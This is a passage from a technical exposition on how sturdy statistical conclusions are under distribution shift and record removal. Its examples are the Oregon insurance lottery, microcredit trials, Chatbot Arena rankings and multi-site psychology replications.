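
Suppose a policymaker claims that the average treatment effect is above some threshold c. Spini's δ* is the smallest KL divergence between a new covariate distribution and the experiment's at which the claim fails. Only marginal shifts count, because Spini assumes that people with the same covariates respond in the same way everywhere. The closest distribution is therefore an exponential tilt by the conditional average treatment effect, τ(x):

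δ*(c) = −log E[exp(−λ(τ(X) − c))],

where λ is the number that brings the average effect down to c. At c = 0, exp(−δ*) is the directional s-value for the covariates. For a claim that an effect is negative, the signs are reversed.

Spini prefers KL divergence to a comparison of averages because a population can change greatly while its averages stay the same. If insurance helps poorer recipients and harms richer ones, a wider spread of incomes around the same average could reverse the overall effect. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, KL divergence also has the same value whether income is expressed in dollars or as a logarithm.

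Estimating τ(x) is the difficult part. Machine-learning methods such as LASSO and random forests can smooth the differences between groups too much, which makes a result look more robust than it is. For example, the two equally large groups from the job-training section have mean gains of +3 and −1, which gives a δ* of 0.13. If a method pulls both estimates halfway towards the overall mean of 1, they become +2 and 0. The overall mean is still right, but δ* rises to log 2, or 0.69, because the average now reaches zero only in a population made up entirely of the second group.

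Spini corrects for such errors with people's actual outcomes. If a method overestimates the effect in some group, treated people there will do worse than predicted on average, or controls will do better. The correction divides each person's prediction error by the probability of the treatment that person received and reverses its sign for controls. It then multiplies the result by −λ exp(−λ(τ(x) − c)), the rate at which the exponential in the formula changes with the estimated effect. With this correction, small errors in τ(x) cancel to first order. Spini also estimates the effects on one part of the data and evaluates the formula on another, so nobody's own outcome influences their prediction. The estimate of δ* is approximately normal in large samples if the errors in the predicted outcomes shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

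### Sturdy and fragile outcomes

Spini reports δ*(0) for twelve outcomes and suggests that researchers publish it as a "third number" next to the estimate and its standard error. The table shows five of the twelve, with the s-values added.

| Outcome | Effect of winning (percentage points) | δ*(0) | Standard error of δ* | exp(−δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outpatient visit | +6.2 | 0.424 | 0.152 | 0.65 |
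| Any out-of-pocket spending | −5.8 | 0.327 | 0.102 | 0.72 |
| Ever had a cholesterol test | +3.6 | 0.158 | 0.073 | 0.85 |
| Any prescription drug | +2.6 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| Any emergency room visit | +0.8 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.99 |

By our own check, not Spini's, all twelve outcomes would count as unstable under the 0.6 rule, because an outcome would need a δ* above 0.51 to pass and the highest is 0.424. Six of the twelve would pass under the later threshold of 0.85 for directional s-values.

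The ranking mostly reflects the size of the effects. For small shifts, δ* is roughly the squared average effect divided by twice the variance of the group effects. Solving for the variance suggests that the group effects have a standard deviation of 5 to 8 percentage points for all five outcomes in the table. Some of that spread may be noise. With 23,741 respondents, estimating the effect separately in each of the 64 groups would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points by chance alone. Spini notes that the original study had too little statistical power for conclusions about individual subgroups. The debiasing step reduces the error from this noise but does not eliminate it, so the exact values of δ* are less reliable than the broad ranking.

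### Distances to other states

To judge whether 0.327 is a large shift, Spini compares the people in the experiment with people in each state who would roughly have met the lottery's conditions. Spini selects the latter from pooled 2008 to 2012 data from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey. The survey records all six characteristics except smoking.

| Eligible population | KL divergence from the experiment |
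|---|---|
| Oregon | 0.127 |
| Washington | 0.137 |
| Colorado | 0.156 |
| Texas | 0.184 |
| Florida | 0.227 |
| California | 0.360 |
| Massachusetts | 0.511 |
| Mississippi | 1.11 |
| Vermont | 1.61 |

The distances in the table leave out smoking habits, which probably differ between states. By the chain rule from the first section, the full KL divergence is that of the five census characteristics plus the average divergence of smoking given those five. The census data give only the first term, so every distance in the table is a lower bound. Spini tries three guesses for the missing term. If it is zero, 24 states are closer than 0.327, and the offer of insurance would reduce out-of-pocket spending in all of them. If it adds 20% to the distance, on the grounds that one characteristic is missing and five are present, 19 states remain within 0.327. If it doubles the distance, only Oregon,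 Washington and Colorado do. The 20% figure has a weak basis, since one characteristic can easily differ more between two states than five others combined.

Even Oregon's eligible population is 0.127 away from the experiment. Spini attributes this to the pooling of census years, to people who did not answer the experiment's survey, and to differences between those who joined the waiting list and those who did not. For prescription drugs, δ* is 0.054, so no state, including Oregon, is close enough for the sign to be guaranteed.

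These comparisons also treat δ* as known exactly. Spini recommends focusing on a lower confidence bound, because an estimate that is too high overstates robustness, but then compares the states with the point estimate. We therefore repeated the comparison with a one-sided 95% lower bound, which for out-of-pocket spending is 0.327 − 1.645 × 0.102, or about 0.16. Only Oregon, Washington and Colorado are closer than that if smoking adds nothing to the distance, and only Oregon is if smoking adds 20%. For outpatient visits, the most robust outcome, the number of states within the threshold falls from 30 to 5 when the lower bound of 0.17 replaces the point estimate. Sampling error in δ* matters as much here as the missing health variable.

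### States beyond δ*

The effect is sure to keep its sign in a state within δ*, but it may also keep its sign in a state beyond δ*. In the job-training example from the first section, the average gain falls to zero when the share of participants under 40 drops to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.087. If that share instead rises to 90%, the divergence is larger, at 0.116, but the average gain doubles to $800. So, given Spini's results, insurance could still lower out-of-pocket spending in California or Vermont.

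A state's differences from the experiment matter when they are in the harmful direction. Spini describes that direction using the least-favourable population, which is the population closest to the experiment's in which the effect on out-of-pocket spending is zero.

| Characteristic | Experiment | Least-favourable population |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Educated beyond high school | 33.3% | 27.9% |
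| White | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Over 50 | 33.4% | 29.3% |
| Urban | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Female | 59.4% | 58.4% |

The offer reduced spending most among smokers and among older, more educated and White recipients, so the tilt gives these groups less weight. The share of smokers changes most, and smoking is the characteristic that the census survey doesn't measure.

These changes are all fairly small. We calculate that if the six characteristics were independent, changing their shares this much would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.04. Most of the 0.327 must therefore come from changes in how the characteristics combine, with some of the 64 groups becoming much more common and others much rarer. A real state is unlikely to differ from Oregon in exactly that pattern, though part of the pattern may reflect chance differences between small groups.

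### Distance as detectability

Spini also translates KL divergence into the number of people one would have to survey to notice a shift. The likelihood-ratio test for a difference between a sample of m people and the experiment uses the statistic

2m × KL(sample‖experiment).

If the populations differ, this grows in proportion to m, and faster the more they diverge. In simulations with a 5% significance level, Spini needed 116 people from Oregon's eligible population to detect a difference with 80% probability, 78 from Texas's and 41 from California's. The least-favourable population for out-of-pocket spending diverges nearly as much as California's, so a sample of about 40 to 55 would probably be enough to detect it. Spini concludes that any shift large enough to reverse the sign must be at least this easy to detect.

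The rule is only approximate, because two shifts with similar divergences can need different sample sizes. Michigan is barely further from the experiment than Florida (0.246 against 0.233), but detecting its difference takes 53 people instead of 67. A detectable shift also doesn't have to be unusual, as the figure for Oregon itself shows. A policymaker who could survey a few hundred eligible people about all six characteristics would hardly need δ*, because they could reweight the experiment to match those people and estimate the effect directly.

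The divergences of the most distant states may be partly noise. Even when two populations are identical, a sample from one differs from the other by chance. With five yes-or-no characteristics, the test statistic implies that the estimated KL divergence would then average about 31/(2m), or 0.16 for a sample of 100. Vermont and Wyoming, which have the largest divergences in Spini's comparison (1.61 and 1.54), are among the least populous states, so their samples may be small.

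### Differences that covariates do not capture

These comparisons all assume that people who match on the six characteristics respond equally to an offer in every state. The effect of an offer depends on how many people take it up. Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024) find in *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* that the lottery's effect on insurance coverage varied with age and race. The six characteristics account for some of this variation, but take-up also depends on the paperwork, and a state with a simpler application form could have larger effects in all 64 groups.

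Hospital records showed that gaining insurance increased emergency room visits in Oregon, but studies of the 2006 health reform in Massachusetts found that visits fell or stayed the same. Kowalski (2018), in *Reconciling Seemingly Contradictory Results from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, first reweighted the Oregon results to match the age, sex and language of people who gained insurance in Massachusetts. The reweighted results still predicted an increase, of 0.23 visits per person over about 19 months, so matching these observed characteristics was not enough to reverse the sign.

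Kowalski then compared people in Oregon by how readily they enrolled. Insurance increased visits by 0.27 among those who enrolled only if they won the lottery. Those who did not enroll even when they won were healthier, and Kowalski estimates that insurance would have reduced their visits by 0.29. In Massachusetts, nearly 90% of people already had insurance before the reform, so those who gained it resembled the reluctant group in Oregon. Extrapolating to them gives a fall of 0.58 visits, but the standard error is 0.59 and the calculation assumes that effects change linearly with reluctance to enroll. The explanation is therefore plausible but far from proven. Still, it shows how health differences not captured by age, sex and language can make an effect positive in one state and negative in another.

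When nobody has measured the relevant characteristic, an analyst can ask how influential it would have to be. As the job-training section explained, the resulting error is the product of how strongly the characteristic changes the effect and how much more common it is in the target. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* replaces both factors with shares of variance, which do not depend on units. Let R²_τ be the share of the remaining variation in individual effects that the hidden characteristic explains, after accounting for the recorded covariates. Let R²_S be the share it explains of the remaining variation in whether a person belongs to the trial or the target. To reverse the sign, the characteristic must satisfy

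R²_τ × R²_S ≥ V × (effect/σ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in individual effects, and V is the variance of trial membership that the recorded covariates leave unexplained. The right-hand side is the robustness value. An analyst can treat a recorded characteristic, such as age, as hidden, calculate the same product for it, and compare the result with the robustness value. If the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age is 0.02, a hidden characteristic would have to be twice as strong as age by this measure.

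No experiment can measure σ, which is the weak point. To see how much σ matters, we applied the formula to out-of-pocket spending. We assumed that the trial and the target are the same size and have the same recorded covariates, which gives V = 0.25.

| Assumed σ (percentage points) | Robustness value | R² needed if both shares are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.17 | 41% |
| 70 | 0.0017 | 4% |

The first row assumes that individual effects vary about as much as the group effects seem to. The second uses an upper bound that Asiaee, Pal and Huling suggest, the square root of the sum of the outcome variances in the two arms. This is an upper bound only if people's outcomes with and without treatment are not negatively correlated. The same finding looks very sturdy in one row and very fragile in the other. In simulations that instead limited the strength of the hidden characteristic directly,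 the range of possible effects never contained the true effect when the assumed strength was too low, and always did once it was high enough. The analyst still has to justify the assumption, because the method only calculates what follows from it.

### Designing studies that carry over

Researchers can also consider these risks before they collect data. Miao, Zhao and Kang (2025), in *SLOPE and Designing Robust Studies for Generalization*, measure how quickly a result starts to change when people with the same covariates begin to respond differently in the target. They reweight the outcomes O within each covariate group by exp(γO), where γ = 0 means no difference, and define SLOPE as the rate at which the parameter changes with γ at that point. For a mean,

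SLOPE = the average over the target's covariates of Var(O | X).

A slight tilt raises a group's mean by γ times the variance within the group. A study is therefore less sensitive if its covariates explain most of the variation in outcomes, or if the target population is mostly people whose outcomes vary little.

SLOPE does not directly measure the stability of a sign. Miao and colleagues note that it may not exist when the parameter is the sign itself, since a sign jumps instead of changing gradually. But the two questions are related. For small shifts, bringing a mean of μ to zero requires γ to be about −μ/SLOPE, and by our calculation the KL divergence is then about

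μ²/(2 × SLOPE).

Halving SLOPE doubles the shift needed to reverse the sign of the estimate, as long as the mean stays the same. But if a more uniform study population also has a smaller average effect, a smaller shift could reverse the sign.

Miao and colleagues apply the measure to an anti-poverty programme that researchers tested in several countries. They treat each of five countries in turn as the source and predict households' consumption under the programme in the others. SLOPE is between 0.13 and 0.20 when the source is India or Peru, and about 0.24 when it is Ghana or Honduras, where consumption varies more among households with similar starting points. Because the programme ran in every country, they could compare the predictions with actual consumption, and the errors were close to what SLOPE implied. However, the exercise concerns average consumption rather than the programme's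 effect, which may be very uneven even in a country where consumption is predictable.

They also use SLOPE to choose how to measure health. The original study averaged three scores equally: not missing work through illness, the ability to perform daily activities, and perceived health. The weights with the lowest SLOPE for carrying results from India to Ethiopia are 10%, 55% and 35%, respectively. For results from Peru, all the weight goes to not missing work. That index would carry over more reliably, but it would ignore the other two aspects of health the researchers set out to measure.

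The advice also depends on how the analyst models the shift. If the analyst assumes only that the mean outcome in each group differs by at most γ, SLOPE is 1 for every study, so the analyst cannot use it to choose between designs. Miao and colleagues also assume that everyone in the target has counterparts in the source, so a low SLOPE does not protect against a trial leaving out whole groups of people.

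Recording more covariates avoids some of these difficulties because it reduces the unexplained variation without narrowing the study population or changing the outcome. But to apply a result to a particular population, researchers need data on the same covariates there. The Oregon survey asked about smoking, but without matching data from other states, Spini could only guess how much smoking added to their distance from the Oregon study population.

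## Microcredit trials and chatbot rankings: signs that reverse when a few records are dropped

Spini's δ* concerns changes in the mix of groups in a study, while people in each group respond as before. A cruder change is to drop a few records. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Broderick, Giordano and Meager look for the smallest fraction of a data set whose removal reverses a conclusion. A reversal can mean that the estimate changes sign, gains or loses statistical significance, or becomes significant in the opposite direction.

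One motivation for checking whether dropping a few records changes a result is that surveyors fail to find some households, others refuse to answer, and data processing introduces errors. None of these problems can safely be assumed to be random. The other motivation is distribution shift between the people studied and the people a policy affects.

### Influence scores

An exact search would have to repeat the analysis for every subset. There are about a billion ways to drop 4 records out of 400, so at one second per analysis the search would take 33 years.

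Broderick and colleagues approximate the search instead. They give every record a weight of 1 and calculate each record's influence score, which is the rate at which the estimate changes with that record's weight. For a mean of N records, the score is (value − mean) / N. For a regression slope, it is the influence from the first-order shortcut for Anscombe's quartet, divided by N.

In a linear approximation, dropping a set of records lowers the estimate by the sum of their scores. To reverse a positive estimate, the analyst drops the highest-scoring records, in order, until their scores add up to more than the estimate, then reruns the original analysis once without them. If the sign changes, the finding is certainly fragile, because the rerun involves no approximation. An even smaller set of records might also reverse the sign.

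### Seven microcredit trials

Microcredit programmes offer small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Researchers have run randomized trials of these programmes in seven countries. Broderick and colleagues compared the average business profit of households with and without better access to loans.

| Country | Effect on profit (standard error) | Households to drop to reverse the sign | Households to drop for a significant reversal |
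|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.006%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households. Access to credit seemed to lower profit by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. Dropping one particular household changes the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Dropping 15 households gives a significant gain of $7.03, and dropping 14 others gives a significant loss of $10.96. Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022), in slides also titled *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, write that the original null result would suggest disinvesting from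 microcredit.

Dropping the one household moves the estimate by about $4.95. If the two arms of the trial were equally large, the household's profit must have been roughly $41,000 away from the average in its arm. The squared standard error is approximately the sum of the squared influence scores, so this household accounts for about 70% of the squared standard error. Without the household, the standard error falls from 5.88 to 3.19.

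None of the seven estimates is statistically significant, so every sign was already in doubt and the Mexican reversal is less surprising than it sounds. But Broderick and colleagues find similar fragility in more precise results. They pooled all seven trials in a Bayesian model designed to accommodate extreme profits. The model's estimate of the effect on positive profits is 0.078, with a standard error of 0.033, and dropping 74 households, or 0.2% of the total, makes it negative.

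The Oregon lottery gives stronger evidence. Winning it raised the share of people who did not describe their health as poor by 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.5. Dropping 156 of more than 23,000 respondents (0.67%) reverses the sign, and dropping 224 makes the estimated effect significantly harmful. Dropping between 0.3% and 1.2% of respondents reverses the sign for each of the other six health outcomes in the same analysis.

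### From dropped records to KL divergence

Dropping records is also a reweighting. If a fraction α of the records goes, every remaining record has a density ratio of 1/(1 − α), so

KL = −log(1 − α).

As with the subsets of Anscombe's points, a removal that reverses the sign gives a lower bound on the s-value, provided the estimate changes continuously with the weights:

s ≥ 1 − α.

The s-value is thus above 0.9999 for the Mexican estimate and at least 0.993 for the Oregon health result. Both are unrestricted s-values, unlike those from Spini's δ*.

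The true s-value can be much closer to 1 than this bound, because dropping records takes a larger KL divergence than is needed to move the mean. Removing the top 1% of a normal distribution lowers its mean by 0.027 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.0101. An exponential tilt lowers the mean by the same amount at a divergence of about 0.00036. A mean of 0.027 standard deviations therefore has an s-value of 0.9996, while the bound from dropping records is only 0.99.

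### Noise relative to the effect

Broderick and colleagues define the noise σ as the standard error multiplied by √N. For a mean, this is simply the standard deviation of the data. In the linear approximation, dropping a fraction α can reverse the sign if

|estimate| / σ ≤ T(α).

T(α) depends on the shape of the distribution of influence scores. For α = 1%, it is 0.027 if the scores are normal and 0.002 if they follow the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. It cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)), which is 0.0995 when α = 1%.

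The left-hand side is the signal-to-noise ratio that determines the s-value of a normal mean. It equals the t-statistic divided by √N, so a result can be highly significant and still change sign when 1% of the records are dropped. The table assumes normal influence scores.

| Number of records | Largest t-statistic that dropping 1% can reverse |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 |
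| 1,000,000 | 26.6 |

Findings of no significant effect are even easier to overturn in large samples. With more than about 5,400 records and normally distributed scores, dropping 1% of the records can turn an estimate of zero into a significant effect in either direction. A significant result can be robust in a sample of any size if the effect is large enough relative to the noise.

Dropping a few records can reverse an estimate's sign even after outliers, one source of noise, have been removed. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. The study had also estimated the programme's effect on the consumption of ineligible neighbours, after removing every consumption value above 10,000. In the last period, dropping 30 of the remaining records (0.7%) reverses the neighbours' estimated gain, and dropping three makes it non-significant.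 Reversing the estimated gain among the poor households, where the signal-to-noise ratio is higher, requires dropping 697 records (6.6%).

The upper limit on T(α) also links α, the fraction of records dropped, to the s-value. For small shifts, the smallest KL divergence that brings a mean to zero is half the squared signal-to-noise ratio. Dropping records to bring the mean to zero requires an α of at least about the squared ratio, or twice that divergence. For instance, if a mean has an s-value of 0.98, dropping less than about 4% of the records cannot reverse its sign.

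### Where the approximation fails

Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin to 998 points at (1, −0.5) and two points at (100, 100). The slope is 0.93. The two distant points have influence scores of 0.034 each and all the others have negative scores, so the approximation predicts that dropping points cannot make the slope negative. But without the two distant points, the slope is −0.5.

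Dropping 0.2% of the data is enough to reverse the result here, although Broderick and colleagues interpret such a failed search as a sign that no small fraction can. Their error bounds depend on how smoothly the estimate responds to the weights, and extreme values of x make that response very uneven. Refitting the line without the two highest-scoring points would have revealed the problem, even though the approximation predicted only a small change.

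For a slope with a single explanatory variable, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, use an exact formula. Dropping a set S lowers the slope by

(sum of x × residual over S) / (sum of x² over the remaining records).

The linear approximation keeps all the records in the denominator, even those being dropped. In the example, dropping both distant points reduces the denominator from 20,998 to 998, so the actual change is about 21 times as large as predicted. Dropping only one of them lowers the slope to 0.86, because the other still keeps the slope high. Records that have little influence individually can therefore have a large influence together.

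A greedy search drops the most influential record, refits the line and repeats. This captures some joint influence, but the search never puts a record back. Konrad and Kuschnig give a five-point example in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three, so the greedy search cannot find that set.

Their own algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible change. It scores every record by x × residual + ηx², selects the k records with the highest scores, and calculates the exact change from dropping them. It then sets η to that change and repeats until the set stops changing. They prove that this always finds the k records whose removal changes the estimate most. Each round takes time proportional to the number of records, whereas checking every set of 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond each. With additional covariates,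 the guarantee applies only if the adjustment for them stays fixed when records are dropped.

The linear approximation also breaks down near the edge of a parameter's range. In the pooled microcredit model, one parameter is the standard deviation of the effect on losses across countries. Broderick and colleagues selected 177 households whose removal, according to the approximation, would lower the logarithm of this standard deviation from −2.3 to −4.1. When they refitted the model without those households, the logarithm rose to −0.15.

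Failing to find a small set of records that reverses a sign does not prove that none exists, just as a failed local search for a slope's s-value does not prove robustness. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, found influential sets more effectively than earlier methods, but ruling out such sets remained difficult for regressions with three or more dimensions. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, developed an efficient algorithm that can certify that no set of a given size overturns a result. They ran it on well-known economic data sets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of records, and obtained the first useful guarantees for four or more dimensions.

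The algorithm calculates a lower and an upper bound on how far dropping k records can move a coefficient. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the bounds to be close together when p + k√p is much smaller than n, where p is the number of dimensions and n the number of records. With 100 dimensions and 20,000 records, k would have to be far below 2,000. It is not known whether the bounds stay close for fragile regressions. A certificate also covers only deletions. If the data are normal with a mean of 0.05 standard deviations, removing any 1% of a large sample won't reverse the mean's sign, yet its s-value is 0.999.

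### Small effects and unusual records

Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, argue that a change of sign is a poor test for problematic influence because it can flag stable effects and miss serious problems. For example, dropping a few records could reverse the sign of a small effect even if every record is accurate and ordinary, while one wrong record could double the estimate of a large effect without changing its sign.

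They test instead whether the most influential set moves the estimate more than sampling variation would explain. The analyst removes that set, divides the remaining records into blocks, and finds the maximum influence within each block. These maxima show how much the largest influence normally varies, and the analyst uses them to calculate a p-value for the observed influence. If the data have heavy tails and the set has a fixed size, the maxima follow a Fréchet distribution, in which very large influence is fairly common. If the data have light tails, or the set grows slowly with the sample, they follow a Gumbel distribution, in which extreme influence is much rarer. Among other applications, they test the finding that rugged terrain helps economic development in Africa but hinders it elsewhere, a contrast that may depend on two small island nations.

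This test is useful for deciding whether to investigate particular records, but passing it does not make a sign stable. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with normal errors, a correct model and no outliers. When the noise was high, dropping less than 1% of the points was still enough to reverse the slope, because the effect was small compared with the variation around it, even though nothing was wrong with the records.

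The removal is a worst case, because the analyst chooses records by their outcomes and no real population lacks exactly the 1% of people who benefited most. The closest distribution behind an s-value is also a worst case. Still, the mean shifts by only 0.027 standard deviations for normal data, and a real population could easily differ by that much for other reasons. Broderick and colleagues do not recommend discarding fragile results. They suggest treating them as less applicable to other populations, which seems right for the Oregon findings. For the Mexican trial, the first step should be to check the one household's reported profit.

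### Chatbot rankings

Language-model leaderboards rank models by estimated scores, so the order of two models is the sign of the difference between their scores. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into a score θ for each model, assuming that model i beats model j with probability

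1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) apply influence scores to these differences in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. To test whether the top model can lose its place, they compare it with each rival, starting with the closest. They drop the votes that favour the leader most, including votes that involve neither of the two models. They then recompute all the scores, so every reversal they report is exact, though the method can miss some.

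| Data | Judge | Votes or matches dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
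| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets matter more because a vote affects a score in proportion to the gap between the outcome and its predicted probability. A loss in a match that the model had a 95% chance of winning counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent. Dropping three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

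Chatbot Arena also publishes rankings based on confidence intervals, which should be less likely to place one nearly tied model above another. But Huang and colleagues found that, in some of these rankings too, removing a small fraction of votes made the sole leader lose or share first place.

Huang and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of MT-bench to its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. They recommend that other leaderboards use more discriminating prompts, collect better annotations and ask voters how confident they are. Better votes would probably help, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. MT-bench included only six models, and dropping 92 votes replaced GPT-4 in first place with Claude-v1, a model from a different company. The top two on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model, and the order of two nearly equal models will be fragile however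 good the votes are. The basketball data support this explanation, since the results came from actual games and dropping 17 of nearly 110,000 was enough to change the top team. Huang and colleagues also report that fragility depends on the gap between scores.

The s-value for the order of the top two models on Chatbot Arena is at least 0.99997, so a reader choosing between them should treat them as tied. This s-value applies only to that pair, and the difference between the first model and the 43rd could be very stable.

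### Predicting the effect in another country

After households are dropped from the Mexican trial, the remaining data still come from Mexico. Predicting the effect in a country without a trial is harder, because reweighting households from elsewhere cannot reproduce that country's interest rates or loan sizes. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) tests such predictions by holding out one of the seven microcredit countries at a time and predicting the effect on household revenue there from the other six.

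The analysis adjusts for differences between households, such as age, education and business ownership, and describes each country's lending by the type of promotion, the annual interest rate, and the average loan as a share of income. These three features, their squares and their pairwise products give nine terms. Average revenue may depend on all nine, with separate coefficients for households with and without access to credit. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of the nine coefficients remain unknown for each group. Surveying more households in the same countries would make these comparisons more precise but would not increase their number.

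Suppose, for example, that access to credit raises revenue by $10 where interest rates are low and loans are small, and by $22 where interest rates are high and loans are large. Together, the two features add $12, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributes. In a country with high interest rates and small loans, the effect could therefore be positive or negative, and of any size. But if neither feature can change the effect by more than $10, the high interest rate must add between $2 and $10, so the effect there is positive, between $12 and $20.

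Boyarsky and colleagues impose three restrictions in turn:

- A one-standard-deviation change in any term changes revenue by at most one standard deviation of revenue.
- Higher interest rates do not increase the benefit of access to credit, either directly or through their products with other features.
- No square or product has a larger coefficient than any of the three basic features in the same arm. This is a strict form of the "effect hierarchy" principle from experimental design.

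The table gives the width of the range of possible effects after each step. The reported percentage reductions imply the approximate values.

| Restrictions | Width for Bosnia | Width for Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each coefficient | about 4,800 | about 9,300 |
| Plus the interest-rate restriction | 4,390 | about 6,500 |
| Plus effect hierarchy | 90 | 6,417 |

The sign for Bosnia is settled only at the last step, when the range becomes 37.1 to 127.3. The trial there found an effect of 79.8, which is inside that range. Morocco's trial estimate is almost the same, at 80.9, but its range is still −1,653 to 4,763, so its sign remains unsettled. Extrapolating to Morocco's lending conditions is harder because about 89% of the length of their difference from the average of the six source countries lies in directions in which those countries do not vary, compared with 46% for Bosnia.

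The restriction that settles the sign is hard to justify. In Bosnia, the interest rate has the smallest coefficient of the three basic features, so its coefficient sets the limit for those of all six squares and products. One of these is the product of promotion and loan size, which has nothing to do with interest rates. If the rule compares each product only with the two features that form it, the range is just 4.3% narrower than with the cap alone, and the sign is still undetermined.

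Sampling error adds further doubt, since the 95% limits around Bosnia's range run from −1,070 to 1,407. The result also depends on the random division of the data during estimation. In four of seven divisions, no set of coefficients satisfies both the data and the restrictions. In the other three, the lower end of the range is positive but falls as low as 0.3.

Moderate changes in Bosnia's own lending terms matter less. The range stays positive for all 21 interest rates that Boyarsky and colleagues tried and for 16 of 21 loan sizes. But the range includes zero if they remove any one of the six source countries.

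## Multi-site replications: what real shifts between populations look like

The s-value, δ* and the search for influential records are all based on the most damaging change in the data, but real populations rarely differ in exactly that way. Finding out how they do differ requires running the same study in many places. Psychologists have organised several such projects to check whether published experiments replicate.

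### 680 studies at 65 sites

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin and colleagues analyse two of these projects. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested ten hypotheses on 29 groups of participants. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites tested another 15. If each test of a hypothesis at a site counts as one study, the Pipeline project supplies 140 studies and Many Labs 1 supplies 540.

For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues take one site as the source and another as the target. They use the source's full data and only the target's covariates to predict the effect found at the target. Because the target site also ran the experiment, they can check the prediction against its result.

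If two sites had the same distribution, their estimates would differ only by sampling error, so a 95% prediction interval based on sampling error would contain the target's estimate for about 95% of pairs of source and target sites. Jin and colleagues find that these intervals contain the target's estimate too rarely. They then assume covariate shift, reweight the source to match the target's covariates and calculate new intervals, but these also contain it too rarely. The reweighted estimates are often no closer to the target's than the original ones.

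### Putting both kinds of shift on one scale

The gap that remains after the covariate adjustment reflects conditional shift. In raw units it is hard to compare with anything, because one experiment may record answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and another in dollars. Jin and colleagues therefore standardize both kinds of shift:

- Conditional shift is the remaining gap divided by the standard deviation of the variation that the covariates do not explain.
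- Covariate shift is the difference in the covariates between the two sites, measured in standard deviations of those covariates.

For example, suppose average attitudes at two sites differ by 2.5 points after adjustment, and attitudes among people with the same covariates have a standard deviation of 25 points. The conditional shift is then 0.1. If participants' average ages differ by 1.5 years and ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the covariate shift in age is 0.15.

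On this scale, the conditional shift is usually no larger than the covariate shift. This is useful because an analyst can calculate the covariate shift before anyone runs the experiment at the target site. The pattern appears only after standardization because covariates such as age and gender typically explain little of how people respond in an experiment. In raw units, the conditional part of a gap can therefore be much larger than the covariate part, even if the two standardized shifts are equal.

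### The random-shift model

To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues assume that the new population is a random reweighting of the old one, as in the comparison of two hospitals in the first section. They divide all possible records, covariates and outcomes together, into J small cells of equal probability. They then multiply each cell's probability by an independent positive random weight W with mean 1, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The resulting shift has no preferred direction. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler argue in *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* that many real shifts arise this way, when many small changes in a population and its environment combine.

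The effect on a mean follows from ordinary probability theory. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of Z in the original population, and mⱼ the mean of Z in cell j. For large J, the mean changes by approximately

(1/J) Σ (Wⱼ − 1)(mⱼ − μ).

This is an average of many independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal. If the cells are small enough that Z hardly varies within them, its variance is δ²σ², where

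δ² = Var(W)/J.

(This δ is unrelated to Oster's delta and to Spini's δ*.) A typical random shift therefore moves each variable's mean by about δ of that variable's standard deviations. The same δ applies to age, education and the part of the outcome that no covariate explains, so differences in the covariates indicate how large the conditional shift is likely to be. The conditional shift can still be larger than the covariate shift. Even if δ were known exactly, the conditional shift would exceed δ for about a third of pairs and 2δ for about 5%.

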